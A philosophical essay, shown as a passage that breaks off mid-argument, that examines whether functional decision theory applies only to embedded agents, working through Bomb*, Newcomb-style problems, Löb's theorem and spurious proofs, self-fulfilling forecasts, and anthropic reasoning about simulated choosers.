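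Armstrong compared an agent who reads a forecast that wasn't based on a simulation of her to someone who wakes up in the middle of Parfit's hitchhiker. In that case, a driver finds a stranger dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she believes that he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Armstrong's stranger wakes up after the driver has decided to save him, so his decision about paying can no longer have anything to do with hers. Armstrong thought that the agent's decision likewise had nothing to do with the forecast. The July reply can't accept this exception, because it applies only to an agent who knows that she is not the simulation.

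Schmied thinks that defences of this kind commit their supporters to metaphysical claims as well as a decision theory. When another defender of FDT argued with him about whether the agent "changes" the past, Schmied replied that the defender was making the metaphysical claim that what the person in Bomb* sees is almost certainly not real in some sense. In a later sequence of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that this style of decision theory makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, and that those commitments are true. Positing an induced hallucination is an unusually concrete commitment of this kind.

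### Does a predictable agent have to be part of the world?

The title *FDT only applies to embedded agents* is stronger than the argument supports. FDT's formula also gives Alexei a recommendation, the same one as CDT's. At most, the argument could show that FDT gives distinctive advice only to embedded agents.

FDT's advice can also be distinctive when the agent doesn't believe that anybody can predict her. The twin prisoner's dilemma and Procreation involve no predictor. A commenter on the July post complained that the belief doesn't single out FDT either, because an EDT agent can hold it, and gave counterfactual mugging as an example. In that case, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it had landed heads, he would have given her a larger sum, provided that he had predicted she would pay on tails. An EDT agent who sees tails refuses to pay, however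 sure she is that he can predict her.

The inference to a common cause also has a gap. If two events are causally linked and the later one didn't cause the earlier, they may have a common cause, or the earlier one may have caused the later. In Bomb*, for example, suppose Omega knew nothing about anybody's code, forecast Right for everyone, and put a bomb in every Left box. Seeing the bomb would lead almost everyone to take Right, and if only one person in a trillion trillion would still take Left, the forecasts would be as reliable as the case requires. An FDT agent who knew that Omega worked like this would take Right, since Omega would have forecast Right whatever her function returned.

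The author is therefore right to ask why Y can predict X. An FDT agent can't decide what to do from Omega's record alone. She also needs at least a view on whether the forecast depends on her decision function.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't require such dependence to have a common cause. Two calculators on Earth probably owe their existence to many of the same historical events, so their agreement may look like ordinary common causation. But if somebody found two calculators on different sides of the universe performing the same calculation, she might suspect that humans and aliens had discovered the axioms of arithmetic independently. Two species might also arrive independently at the same theory of rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares say that laws of nature or mathematical structures might explain the agreement, but that the relationship is "not necessarily 'causal'". They take no position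 on what kind of thing a mathematical function is.

A defender of the July argument could reply that X still needs evidence before she can rationally believe that a distant alien reasons as she does. That seems true, just as somebody has to find the second calculator or have a good reason to expect one. But the evidence for the agreement needn't be a cause of it. An agent who knows that both calculators work can infer the far one's display from the near one's, even if nothing in their histories connects them.

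Replacing the common cause with a common function would easily repair the argument. It would then show that something in Y's universe computes or models X's function. That is all FDT needs, but it doesn't imply that X is in that universe. For example, a video game could contain a working model of Alexei, who plays it from outside. If a character in the game used this model to decide how much treasure to leave in a chest, Alexei would face Newcomb's problem.

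Everitt and colleagues would not call this situation dualistic, because the game contains information about Alexei besides his actions. By their standard, the first half of the July argument is nearly true by definition. But Alexei is still outside the game and can look away from the screen.

### Prediction through a narrow channel

The same commenter made a related objection. A model with about a hundred parameters can learn to predict each of a person's moves in rock-paper-scissors from the few moves before it, without any other information about the person. So even an agent that was separate from the universe and communicated with it through a narrow channel would have to keep track of how its choices correlate with things in the universe.

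The author admitted being "quite confused about this issue" but continued to defend the argument. The model predicts only the patterns in the player's fast, unreflective thinking, which psychologists call System 1. She can switch to a different method whenever she wants, or use an external object to generate random moves. So the model hasn't predicted her as an agent, and if somebody used it as the predictor in a Newcomb problem, she should take both boxes.

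If she could play only by habit, she would be predictable, but the author was unsure whether FDT would apply. People who walk in a desert end up going in circles because their steps are slightly asymmetrical. Somebody could predict and exploit this, but it might still be a quirk of the human body with no relevance to decision theory.

The commenter answered that this policy is easy to predict. The predictor expects her to think that he can't predict her and so to take both boxes, which she does. The author replied that a predictor without deep knowledge of her couldn't be right 99 per cent of the time, and that otherwise we should take one box whenever anybody claims to predict us. The commenter agreed that weak predictors are tricky. Thinking the predictor is bad makes an agent more predictable, and an agent can also try to look like someone who will take one box and then take both. The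 commenter knew of no good formal theory of this, but added that it doesn't matter with very good predictors.

On the rock-paper-scissors model itself, FDT's formula supports the author, though for a different reason. The model computes its forecast from the player's earlier moves. Those were outputs of her function on earlier observations, and an FDT agent intervenes only on its output for the present one. In her graph no arrow runs from that output to a forecast based on old moves, so she takes both boxes. (If she will play again, her present move will affect later forecasts. But that is ordinary causation, and a CDT agent would take it into account too.)

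But an opponent can learn much more than a habit from a player's moves. Suppose somebody playing chess against a program over the internet recognises the program from its style and runs a copy of it on the current position. Their forecast now depends on what the program's function returns for that position, and it will be nearly perfect, although the two players have exchanged only moves. So a narrow channel doesn't prevent good prediction, as long as the predictor can use what comes through it to identify the function.

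### What follows from the concession about accuracy

The commenter also pointed out that the predictor doesn't have to be very accurate, because "any edge would work". The author accepted this at once and promised to change the sentence saying that the probability of a correct prediction must be very high.

This correction affects the second half of the argument. The author suspected a simulation because Omega predicts almost perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the dependence without eliminating it. FDT can therefore give distinctive advice to someone whose predictor is crude, and she has much less reason to suspect that she is in a simulation.

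The transparent Newcomb problem shows how much this matters. Suppose the predictor uses rough notes on how the agent reasons to forecast her choice, and is right 51 per cent of the time. The agent sees that box B is full. As before, she would take both boxes if she saw that B was empty.

- If her function returns "one box" on seeing a full box, her expected payoff is 0.51 × $1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,000 = $510,490.
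- If it returns "both boxes", her expected payoff is 0.49 × $1,001,000 + 0.51 × $1,000 = $491,000.

Under FDT she leaves the $1,000 behind, although she can see it and nobody has simulated her. This violates Guaranteed Payoffs, as taking Left does in Bomb*, and she can't explain the loss away by supposing the boxes are a hallucination.

Parfit's hitchhiker works in the same way. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. The driver can do this by reading faces, without simulating the passenger at a cash machine in the city. The passenger is as much a part of the world as the driver, and he has no special reason to doubt that the city is real. Under FDT, he should still pay once he has arrived, even though paying then gains him nothing further.

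### What a model gains by containing the agent

Unlike the July argument, the work of Meulemans and colleagues includes a formal model, which shows more precisely what changes when an agent counts herself as part of the world.

They start from AIXI and replace its beliefs about environments with beliefs about universes that include the agent. As the agent acts and observes, it assigns more probability to universes that correctly predicted both its actions and its observations, so it learns about itself the same way it learns about everything else.

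Its beliefs about itself and others can therefore be correlated. In the twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, suppose the agent considers only two equally likely universes, one in which both twins cooperate and one in which both defect. If it supposes that it cooperates, it rules out the second universe and expects $1,000,000. If it supposes that it defects, it rules out the first and expects $1,000. An agent who treats its own action as separate from the world gives the other twin an even chance of cooperating in either case. It expects $500,000 from cooperating and $501,000 from defecting, so it defects.

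Meulemans and colleagues let the agent learn from experience how similar it is to other agents, so it doesn't have to read their code. Earlier work on cooperation between similar agents often assumed that they could inspect one another's programs, or gave them a numerical similarity score. Meulemans and colleagues describe two ways this similarity might arise. Agents may have a shared origin, like several AI systems built from one base model, or organisms with the same genes. Or they may independently reach similar solutions to similar problems, as the distant calculators do. The July argument's "code" covers shared origin but not independent convergence.

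In the model, an agent has some reason to expect such similarities even before it has met another agent. Its initial beliefs favour universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the first agent's description can be reused for the second. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with initial beliefs of this kind, the agent's behaviour always carries some information about its environment.

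Meulemans and colleagues also prove a result about several such agents interacting. If each agent initially gives some probability to the universe it is in, the agents' predictions converge on the true probabilities, and the agents come close to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. In the standard notion, the Nash equilibrium, each player responds to the others' strategies as if they were independent of her own. Two identical agents in the prisoner's dilemma must therefore defect in a Nash equilibrium, but embedded agents can cooperate.

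So putting the agent into the model brings in correlations that Alexei can ignore, but it doesn't imply that the agent should take Left. The agents in this model follow EDT, so one that saw the bomb and believed it was real would take Right. The July reply also needs the updateless argument or a strong reason to think that the bomb is not real, and an agent's being part of her world doesn't by itself provide either.

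### From being inside the world to not knowing what is outside it

The first half of the July argument uses "embedded" in the structural sense, and the second half needs the epistemic sense. The word "bigger" connects them. A simulated universe is part of something bigger in the sense that something else contains it. But when the author says that X would have to be bigger than the universe to know that nothing contains it, "bigger" refers to how much X can know. Being part of something does not obviously prevent someone from knowing a fact about the whole.

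Demski and Garrabrant's account of dualistic agents does not supply the missing premise. They describe these agents as larger than their environments, which lets such an agent hold every possible environment in its mind. An embedded agent is smaller than her world, so she can't have a complete model of it. But lacking a complete model doesn't stop her from knowing a single fact about her world, such as that it is not a simulation. An accountant can know that a company made a loss last year without knowing what every employee did.

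A more persuasive reason for doubt is that a good enough simulation would look the same from inside, and this applies to unembedded agents too. If two environments would send AIXI the same perceptions, and one of them were a simulation running inside something larger, AIXI couldn't tell which one it was interacting with. Alexei, who is also outside his environment, knows that his game is a game because he can see the room around the screen, which is evidence AIXI lacks.

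The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues are in a similar position to AIXI. Their predictions become accurate, but the hypotheses of a simulated and an unsimulated universe fit the evidence equally well if they predict the same observations and actions. The agents would have to divide their probability between the two according to their initial beliefs. They might be very confident in one of them, but they would still be uncertain, and they would not contradict themselves. The author's allowance for someone who is 99 per cent confident supports this. So the argument can exclude at most certainty, and it does so for any agent who has only her observations to go on, whether or not she is part of the world.

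"Simulation" is also ambiguous. The argument about bigger things concerns the whole universe, but the hypothesis that matters in Bomb* is only that the agent is inside Omega's forecast of this one choice. If the whole universe were a simulation, including Omega, the boxes and the agent's happy life, the bomb would still end that life, and she would have the same reason to avoid it. To exclude the narrower hypothesis, she needs to know how Omega made its forecast, but she doesn't need a view of everything that exists. If she found Omega's working papers and saw that it had used a page of notes, she would have good evidence that no copy of her had ever faced a copy of the boxes. Doubting the papers because they could also be simulated raises the ordinary problem of whether to trust any evidence, which affects the evidence for Omega's reliability just as much.

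The author accepts one remarkable piece of knowledge, about Omega's accuracy, but rejects another, about Omega's method. The agent in Bomb* knows that Omega fails once in a trillion trillion cases. No embedded agent could have watched enough forecasts to establish that figure, so she must have it from a theory of how Omega works or from a source she trusts. If she can know Omega's accuracy in one of these ways, it is hard to see why being part of the world should prevent her from knowing its method.

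Schmied had anticipated some of this in a note to his own post. He wrote that anyone who met a situation like Bomb* in real life should rethink all her assumptions and seriously wonder whether she had gone crazy. But Bomb* is a hypothetical problem, and whoever states a hypothetical problem fixes what the agent believes. The writer of any decision problem views it from outside, and giving the agent a belief doesn't give her that view. It may still be impossible for her to hold all the beliefs she is given, depending on what they are and whether they conflict with one another.

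## Where a contradiction arises and where it does not

"Self-contradictory" could describe FDT's formula, an agent's reasoning about herself, the predictor's task or the description of a case. *FDT only applies to embedded agents* claims that the contradiction is in the description of a case where an embedded agent knows that her universe is not a simulation. But the formula seems a more obvious place to find a contradiction, because it refers to itself.

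### A formula that mentions its own output

Under FDT, the agent's output is whichever action has the highest expected utility on the supposition that it is her output. This definition mentions the output it defines, and definitions of that kind can fail to pick out exactly one thing. For example, no number fits "let n be one greater than n", and every number fits "let n be equal to n".

Yudkowsky and Soares call the self-reference in FDT harmless because the agent can have a variable that stands for her output without knowing its value. In Newcomb's problem, she works out what each of the two outputs would be worth without needing to know which one she will return. She learns that by comparing the results.

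An FDT agent may already have an opinion about what she will return, but the do operator overwrites it. An EDT agent's opinion about herself can affect her choice. If she is certain that she will take both boxes, she gives taking one box a probability of zero. She can't condition on an event with probability zero, so she never considers taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with observing that extreme beliefs about herself can make an EDT agent do anything.

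There is also a worry about size. The variable's name includes the agent's whole model, and the model includes the variable. To write the model out in full, she would apparently have to write it inside itself, and then again inside that, without end. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, his second recursion theorem, shows that she doesn't have to. It implies that a program can contain the means to reconstruct its own complete text and then use that text like any other data. Programmers call the technique quining, and it also works in English:

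Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction, including the quotation. Yet the instruction contains a copy of only its first half, along with directions for rebuilding the rest. An FDT agent's model can refer to itself in the same way.

All this is also true of Alexei, who could use the same formula from outside his game. If the self-reference were a contradiction, it would be one for both embedded and unembedded agents.

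### An agent who can prove too much

A more serious difficulty arises when an agent can prove things about her own choice. In the five-and-ten problem, she can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and she cares only about the money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and her world as two short programs, A and U. U returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5. A knows the text of both programs. She spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of this form:

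"If A returns 5, then U returns x, and if A returns 10, then U returns y."

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If she finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, she takes the $5. Otherwise she takes the $10.

If she searches for long enough, she takes the $5, even though this looks foolproof. One reason is that logicians count an "if… then" sentence as true whenever its "if" part is false. So if A does not return 10, the sentence "if A returns 10, then U returns 0" is true.

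The other reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a sentence S is true if S is provable, then the system can prove S. Let S be "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0".

1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. The agent eventually finds a proof. Since 5 is more than 0, she returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the first half of S is true. A does not return 10, so the second half is true as well.
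4. The agent's proof system can follow steps 1 to 3, since it has the text of both programs. It can therefore prove that if S is provable, S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove S.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent turns down the $10 because she has proved that she would get nothing for taking it, and that conclusion is true only because she turns it down. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It leads her to a bad choice, but it isn't a contradiction. Her proof system can be consistent, and thinking for longer won't help her.

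The obvious repairs don't work reliably. The agent could look for short proofs first and act on whatever she finds. In a world this simple, that gets her the $10. But if somebody rewrites U to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so she may find the spurious one first.

She could also allow for some uncertainty about what she will do, but MIRI gives an example in which this fails. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she would then need a $1,000 hospital check-up. She also believes that she will take the $100 if and only if a ray hits her. If she follows EDT, she reasons that taking the $100 would mean a net loss of $900, so she takes the $1, and her strange belief about herself turns out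 to be true.

Another idea is to have the agent occasionally act at random and learn from the results. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read her source code. A theft she commits at random might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't foresee it or dismisses it as a one-off. If she concluded that she could steal without being punished and made a habit of it, the interviewer would see that in her code and not hire her.

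FDT's formula avoids the spurious proof only because someone else has already worked out what depends on the agent's output and drawn it as arrows in a graph. The agent sets her output to "$10", follows the arrow to the bill she takes, and sees that she gets $10. In the cosmic-ray case, no arrow runs from her output to the ray, so she takes the $100 and the belief about her turns out to be false. An agent who had to work out for herself, by proof, what follows from each output could still be misled by a spurious proof. Demski says in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that EDT also has big problems here when applied to agents who are computer programs and "can prove too much about their own actions".

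Alexei doesn't have this problem. His game takes his choice as an input, so he can simulate it for each option and find that U(5) = 5 and U(10) = 10. He could do this even if he already knew what he was going to choose, because neither calculation depends on that. Emmy's world has no such input. It already contains her program, so she has to ask what would have happened if that program had returned something else. The difficulty therefore comes from being embedded, which is the opposite of what a defence that blames "unembedded FDT" would suggest.

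### Forecasts that cannot come true

Some predictors face an impossible task. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone who wants to map the final route of a road that is still being built. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be accurate, however clever the mapmaker is.

A version of Bomb has the same flaw. Suppose the predictor forecasts which box the agent will actually take, and the agent is a contrarian who takes Left when she sees a bomb and Right when she doesn't. If the predictor forecasts Right, it puts a bomb in Left, and she takes Left. If it forecasts Left, it leaves Left empty and she takes Right, so the forecast is false in both cases.

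That is a perverse way to behave, but it is one of only four possible policies, and another of them causes trouble too.

| If she sees a bomb | If Left is empty | Correct forecasts of her actual choice | Correct forecast of her response to a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Right | Left | Either | Right |
| Left | Right | Neither | Left |

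Most people would avoid the bomb if they saw one and take the free box if they didn't, so either forecast about them would be self-fulfilling. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor can control an agent by choosing among the consistent possibilities. In this case, FDT's advice depends on how the predictor chooses.

If the predictor leaves Left empty whenever both forecasts would be correct, the sensible policy gets the agent a free box and never exposes her to a bomb. Under FDT, at least in the form that chooses whole policies, she should then take Right if she sees a bomb. But if the predictor plants a bomb whenever both forecasts would be correct, the sensible policy costs her $100. She does better with a policy of always taking Left, apart from the tiny risk of burning.

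Bomb* avoids both difficulties because Omega forecasts only how the agent would respond to a bomb, and every policy includes exactly one such response. The perverse agent would take Left in response to a bomb, so Omega leaves the box empty. She then takes Right, but this doesn't make the forecast wrong, because it didn't cover what she would do with an empty box.

A predictor could also forecast probabilities. MIRI discusses matching pennies, a game in which two players each put down a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. If the players try to predict each other, their reasoning can become circular. Researchers at MIRI avoid this by giving each player access to a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about the other player's program but sometimes answers at random. They have proved that stable beliefs then always exist.

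Something similar works for the perverse agent. The predictor can forecast a 50 per cent chance of Right and toss a coin to decide whether to plant the bomb. The agent then takes Right half the time, so the forecast is accurate, though uninformative.

None of this depends on whether the agent is part of the world. If a character in Alexei's game tried to forecast his moves and showed him the forecasts on the screen, Alexei could defy them too.

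### Checking the stipulations of Bomb*

A description is consistent if all of it is true in at least one possible history. In Schmied's description of Bomb*, the agent can see a bomb, Omega has forecast her response to it, the failure rate is tiny, and she believes all of this. FDT implies that she takes Left, and some critics add that she is the real chooser.

Suppose first that Omega never makes mistakes. If there is a bomb in Left, Omega correctly forecast that the agent would take Right when she saw it, so no real agent can see the bomb and take Left. An agent who did so could exist only inside a forecast. *FDT only applies to embedded agents* infers that she must be in a counterfactual simulation, and in this case the inference would be sound.

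But Omega makes mistakes, with probability ε. Suppose the agent would take Left on seeing a bomb. With probability 1 − ε, Omega predicts this correctly and she finds an empty box. With probability ε, Omega predicts Right and plants a bomb, and she takes Left and burns. In Bomb*, ε is 10⁻²⁴, which is greater than zero.

This case is possible. Suppose Omega studies a scan of the agent's brain, misreads one connection, forecasts Right, plants the bomb and dies. Years later the agent walks in, sees the bomb, follows FDT and takes Left. Everything in the description of the case is true in this history. Omega has never simulated her, so she is the real chooser, and she is as much a part of her world as the bomb is.

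Demski thinks that a decision problem should come with a way of putting agents into it, and says in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that some problems "break" when the agents follow certain theories. Bomb* breaks in this sense for FDT agents if Omega is perfect, but not if Omega is fallible.

Other cases don't require the predictor to make a mistake. In the leg case, a perfect predictor wakes only agents who will later cut off a leg. An FDT agent wakes up and cuts, as predicted. With a perfect predictor, no agent can wake up and then refuse to cut, which is what Bentham's Bulldog thinks the agent should do. Schwarz's blackmail case is more like Bomb*, because an agent who would refuse to pay receives a threat only if the blackmailer has misjudged her.

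The failure rate in Bomb* needs some care. Schmied says that Omega has this failure rate "in this situation", which might mean among agents who see a bomb. That rate would be 100 per cent if every agent Omega assessed would take Left. But suppose half of them would take Left and half would take Right. The proportion of those seeing a bomb who prove Omega wrong is then

(½ × ε) ÷ (½ × ε + ½ × (1 − ε)) = ε

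which is exactly the stipulated rate. So even on the stricter reading the case is possible, as long as Omega has assessed the right mixture of people.

The agent's beliefs could also conflict with one another. Suppose that before she looks, she is 99 per cent sure that she would take Left if she saw a bomb. Then she sees one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she really is such a person falls to

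(0.99 × 10⁻²⁴) ÷ (0.99 × 10⁻²⁴ + 0.01 × (1 − 10⁻²⁴)) ≈ 10⁻²²

She should now be almost certain that she is about to take Right. This is odd but not incoherent, and FDT still recommends Left, because its calculation does not depend on what she expects to do. If she had been completely certain that she would take Left, she would have to conclude that Omega had made a mistake about her. The agent in Schmied's monologue for Bomb* reaches this conclusion, curses Omega for its incompetence, decides that she has been unlucky, and takes Left.

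The agent can't coherently be sure that the bomb is there and that she will take Left while also thinking that Omega probably predicted her choice correctly. Bomb* doesn't require her to hold all three beliefs. It gives Omega's general failure rate, which she can accept while believing that she is the exception.

### Would an inconsistent case let FDT off?

Supporters of FDT have themselves argued that we can still learn something about a decision theory from an inconsistent problem. In the dialogue MIRI published, Soares's anonymous correspondent suspects that many problems with perfect predictors are inconsistent, and says that if they are, it doesn't matter what CDT would recommend in them. This is much the same defence as the July one, but on behalf of CDT.

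In the Death in Damascus problem, Death has predicted, without ever being wrong, whether the agent will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will be waiting for her in the city he predicted. If a CDT agent expects to stay, she concludes that she would be safe in Aleppo. If she expects to flee, she concludes that she would be safe in Damascus. Soares says that a machine built to follow the CDT equation exactly would either crash or loop forever. An FDT agent sees that she will meet Death in either city, so she stays in Damascus and avoids the journey.

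Soares doesn't think the problem's inconsistency excuses CDT. A deterministic agent will take only one of her options, so all the others are impossible, but she still has to imagine them to choose. What matters is whether she imagines the right impossibilities. He also says that whether a problem is consistent can depend on the agent's decision theory. For example, the belief in the cosmic-ray case is true of an EDT agent but false of an FDT agent. He considers it a virtue when following a theory makes descriptions of bad outcomes inconsistent.

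He illustrates this with a problem called XOR blackmail. The agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either she has no termites and would pay on receiving the letter, or she has termites and would not pay.

If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would pay gets the letter only when she has no termites, and an agent who would refuse gets it only when she has them. Her policy determines when the letter comes but has no effect on the termites, so paying would waste $1,000.

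An agent who refuses will therefore never receive the letter in a house without termites. But the predictor has to imagine her in exactly that situation to find out that she would refuse. As Soares puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". He adds that the problem also works with a predictor who is right only 99 per cent of the time.

The same is true of Bomb* with a perfect Omega. Because the FDT agent would take Left, it cannot contain a bomb. A bomb there would contradict Omega's perfect prediction, and this protects her whether or not she thinks about simulations. Once Omega can make mistakes, she is no longer fully protected, and the critics ask about the one time the protection fails. On Soares's own view, a defender of FDT couldn't dismiss that question just by showing that the case was inconsistent.

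### Possible, but perhaps unknowable

Even if *FDT only applies to embedded agents* is right that an embedded agent can never know that she isn't in a simulation, it doesn't follow that Bomb* is impossible. People sleep dreamlessly every night, though nobody in a dreamless sleep can know at the time that they are in one. Similarly, the July argument could show at most that no agent in Bomb* can know that she is the real chooser, not that no agent is ever the real chooser there.

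*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* makes a more limited claim about what the agent knows. It agrees with MacAskill that FDT recommends Left in Bomb, but denies that the agent takes Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn. She could lack that knowledge even if she does burn.

The critics can establish that following FDT would kill her without assuming she knows she is the real chooser, since her death depends only on what is in the box. But a bad outcome doesn't show that a decision was bad. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) quotes a comparison with calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. The comparison would be fairer if the passengers had seen an engine on fire before they boarded. To criticise FDT's advice, the critics must also address what the agent had reason to believe.

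However, believing something with good reason doesn't require ruling out every alternative. If no embedded agent can be certain that she isn't in a simulation, and that uncertainty is enough to make MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs inapplicable, then the principle never applies to anyone. Someone choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill would have the same uncertainty, but that would hardly show that she may take the $5. MacAskill suggested a principle for agents who are nearly certain, which would avoid this problem.

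A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* takes the more radical view that a decision problem needn't describe a real situation. A policy specifies a response to every possible observation, including those nobody will ever make. Predictors examine those responses, so it always makes sense to ask what an agent would do if she saw a bomb, but whether the situation is real may depend on her answer. Another commenter objected that if something is happening to her, it is real by definition. The first replied that seeing something happen doesn't guarantee that it is happening. When we ask what someone would do if the sky turned green, the person we imagine sees a green sky, but the actual sky is still blue.

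This explains well how FDT can give advice about a scene that never takes place, and it may be all the defence FDT needs if Omega is perfect. But the commenter uses "impossible" to mean "not happening in actuality", and ignores events with very low probability. It is impossible in that sense for someone who would take Left to find a bomb there, but in the ordinary sense it is only extremely unlikely. The critics are asking what she should do if it has happened.

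## Can the chooser know that she is not the simulation?

In the July reply, the agent who sees the bomb takes Left because she thinks she is inside Omega's forecast. This idea is about twenty years older than the reply and began as an argument about Newcomb's problem, where it suggests that a CDT agent should sometimes take only one box.

David Lewis, one of CDT's best-known defenders, came close to this idea in 1979. He wrote that the ideal way to predict whether he would take his thousand dollars was to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and watch. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described such predictors without noticing that the chooser might then be the replica. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noticed this possibility in a 2005 blog post, as did Neal (2006) in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, a paper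 about what people may infer from their own existence and their place in the world. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, list several later versions and develop the idea into a general theory.

If the predictor simulates the chooser, two choosers face what looks like the same pair of boxes. The real chooser's decision determines which boxes she takes home, and the simulated chooser's decision determines whether the predictor puts a million dollars in box B. If neither can tell which she is, each must allow for both possibilities. A chooser who follows CDT can then count the million as a possible effect of her choice, because her choice determines whether it is in the box if she is the simulation.

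This reasoning differs from FDT's, though both lead to taking one box. Cooper and colleagues point out that a chooser who reasons this way thinks she controls either her own boxes or the prediction, but never both. An FDT agent treats her output as settling both at once.

### Moderate accuracy and near-perfect accuracy

In his 2026 paper, Neal argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. A predictor might sort people into categories. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet and reading, and perhaps in how they approach Newcomb's problem. Someone with the library's records or the churches' membership lists might predict the townspeople's choices with 80 per cent accuracy. This method involves no copy of the chooser. Her choice and the forecast agree because the same things influenced her and the earlier participants from whom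 the predictor learned.

Neal thinks she should take both boxes, for the same reason she should smoke in the smoking lesion case. However her choice and the forecast are connected, the second box is worth an extra $1,000. He is unsure what FDT recommends. Perhaps it also recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has no model of her decision function. Its followers would then usually find box B empty and couldn't claim to be richer. Or perhaps she should imagine all the earlier participants choosing differently along with her, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

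Categories won't give 99.99 per cent accuracy, because a choice may depend on whether an old memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. For that, Neal argues, the predictor would have to measure the chooser's brain and body in great detail and then run her deliberation in advance, together with the room she deliberates in. He doubts that anybody could do this perfectly. Quantum physics rules out an exact copy, and a small error could change the choice of someone who was wavering. Whether a good enough copy is possible is an open empirical question. (A predictor could copy a computer program exactly, but Neal sets that case aside, partly because it isn't clear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.)

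Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. A detailed enough simulation of the chooser would then be conscious, and it could not tell from its experience that it was a simulation. He sets the probability of being the simulation at one half and assumes that the real and simulated choosers both want the real one to do well.

- If she is the real chooser, taking one box costs $1,000, whatever the simulation did.
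- If she is the simulation, taking one box gains the real chooser $1,000,000, whatever the real chooser then does.

The expected advantage of taking one box under CDT is therefore ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. EDT also recommends taking one box, with an advantage of $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy. That is nearly twice as much if the accuracy is close to 1, because EDT also takes into account that if she takes one box, the other chooser has probably done so too.

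CDT recommends taking one box as soon as the chance of being the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001, which is far below even odds. According to the July reply, people in ordinary life may reasonably be 99 per cent confident that they are real. Someone that confident would still gain $9,010 in expectation by leaving the second box.

Neal also considers a predictor who runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. The best plan is then to take one box with probability 0.99983 and otherwise take both, which is worth eight cents more than always taking one. Neal uses this case to show that the real and simulated choosers are separate people who may choose differently, which they could not do if they were one person making one choice.

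Neal concludes that CDT is right in both cases. It takes two boxes against statistical prediction and one box against thought simulation. He argues that FDT applies most clearly when the predictor has an extremely accurate model of the chooser, but that an accurate enough model is conscious, so CDT gives the same answer and FDT is superfluous. He allows that there may be a middle ground, where a model is too accurate to count as sorting by category but not accurate enough to be conscious. That middle ground could be large, since a copy of a chess program predicts the program's moves almost perfectly, and few people would think that either was conscious.

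### The odds in Bomb

In Newcomb's problem, a real chooser and a simulated one both face the boxes, whatever they are disposed to do. Neal can therefore assume that the chooser's decision gives her no evidence about which of them she is. This assumption fails in Bomb. If the simulated chooser sees a bomb, as MacAskill's argument requires, then there is always one simulated chooser looking at a bomb, but a real chooser looks at one only if the predictor forecast that she would take Right.

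To turn this into odds, she needs a rule for self-locating uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues use Generalised Thirding, which makes the probability that she is in a position proportional to the number of times she should expect that position to occur, given her policy. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. If they repeated this many times, about a third of her wakings would follow heads, so "thirders" say that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third. "Halfers" say one half, because she already knew that she would wake at least once.

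Thirding has a well-known problem. Suppose one cosmological theory implies ten trillion intelligent species, another implies ten, and the ordinary evidence favours neither. A philosopher who reasons like a thirder becomes a trillion times more confident in the first theory than in the second, simply because it has more observers. Neal still defends the thirders' answer to Sleeping Beauty, but he reaches it by a different principle, that one should condition on the existence of somebody with exactly one's own memories.

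Let ε be the predictor's error rate, one in a trillion trillion. For simplicity, suppose the simulation and the real chooser follow the same policy, and errors occur only because a careless assistant sometimes fills the boxes wrongly, a possibility Neal mentions.

If the chooser is disposed to take Right, one simulated chooser and an average of 1 − ε real ones see a bomb, so her chance of being real is (1 − ε) ÷ (2 − ε), very slightly below one half. If she is disposed to take Left, one simulated chooser and an average of only ε real ones see a bomb, so her chance of being real is ε ÷ (1 + ε), or about one in a trillion trillion. Halfers get (1 − ε) ÷ 2 and ε ÷ 2 instead, so their disagreement with thirders hardly matters in this case.

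To work out what she should do under CDT, let D be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death, and assume that both choosers care only about what happens to the real one. A real chooser who finds Left empty takes it and pays nothing.

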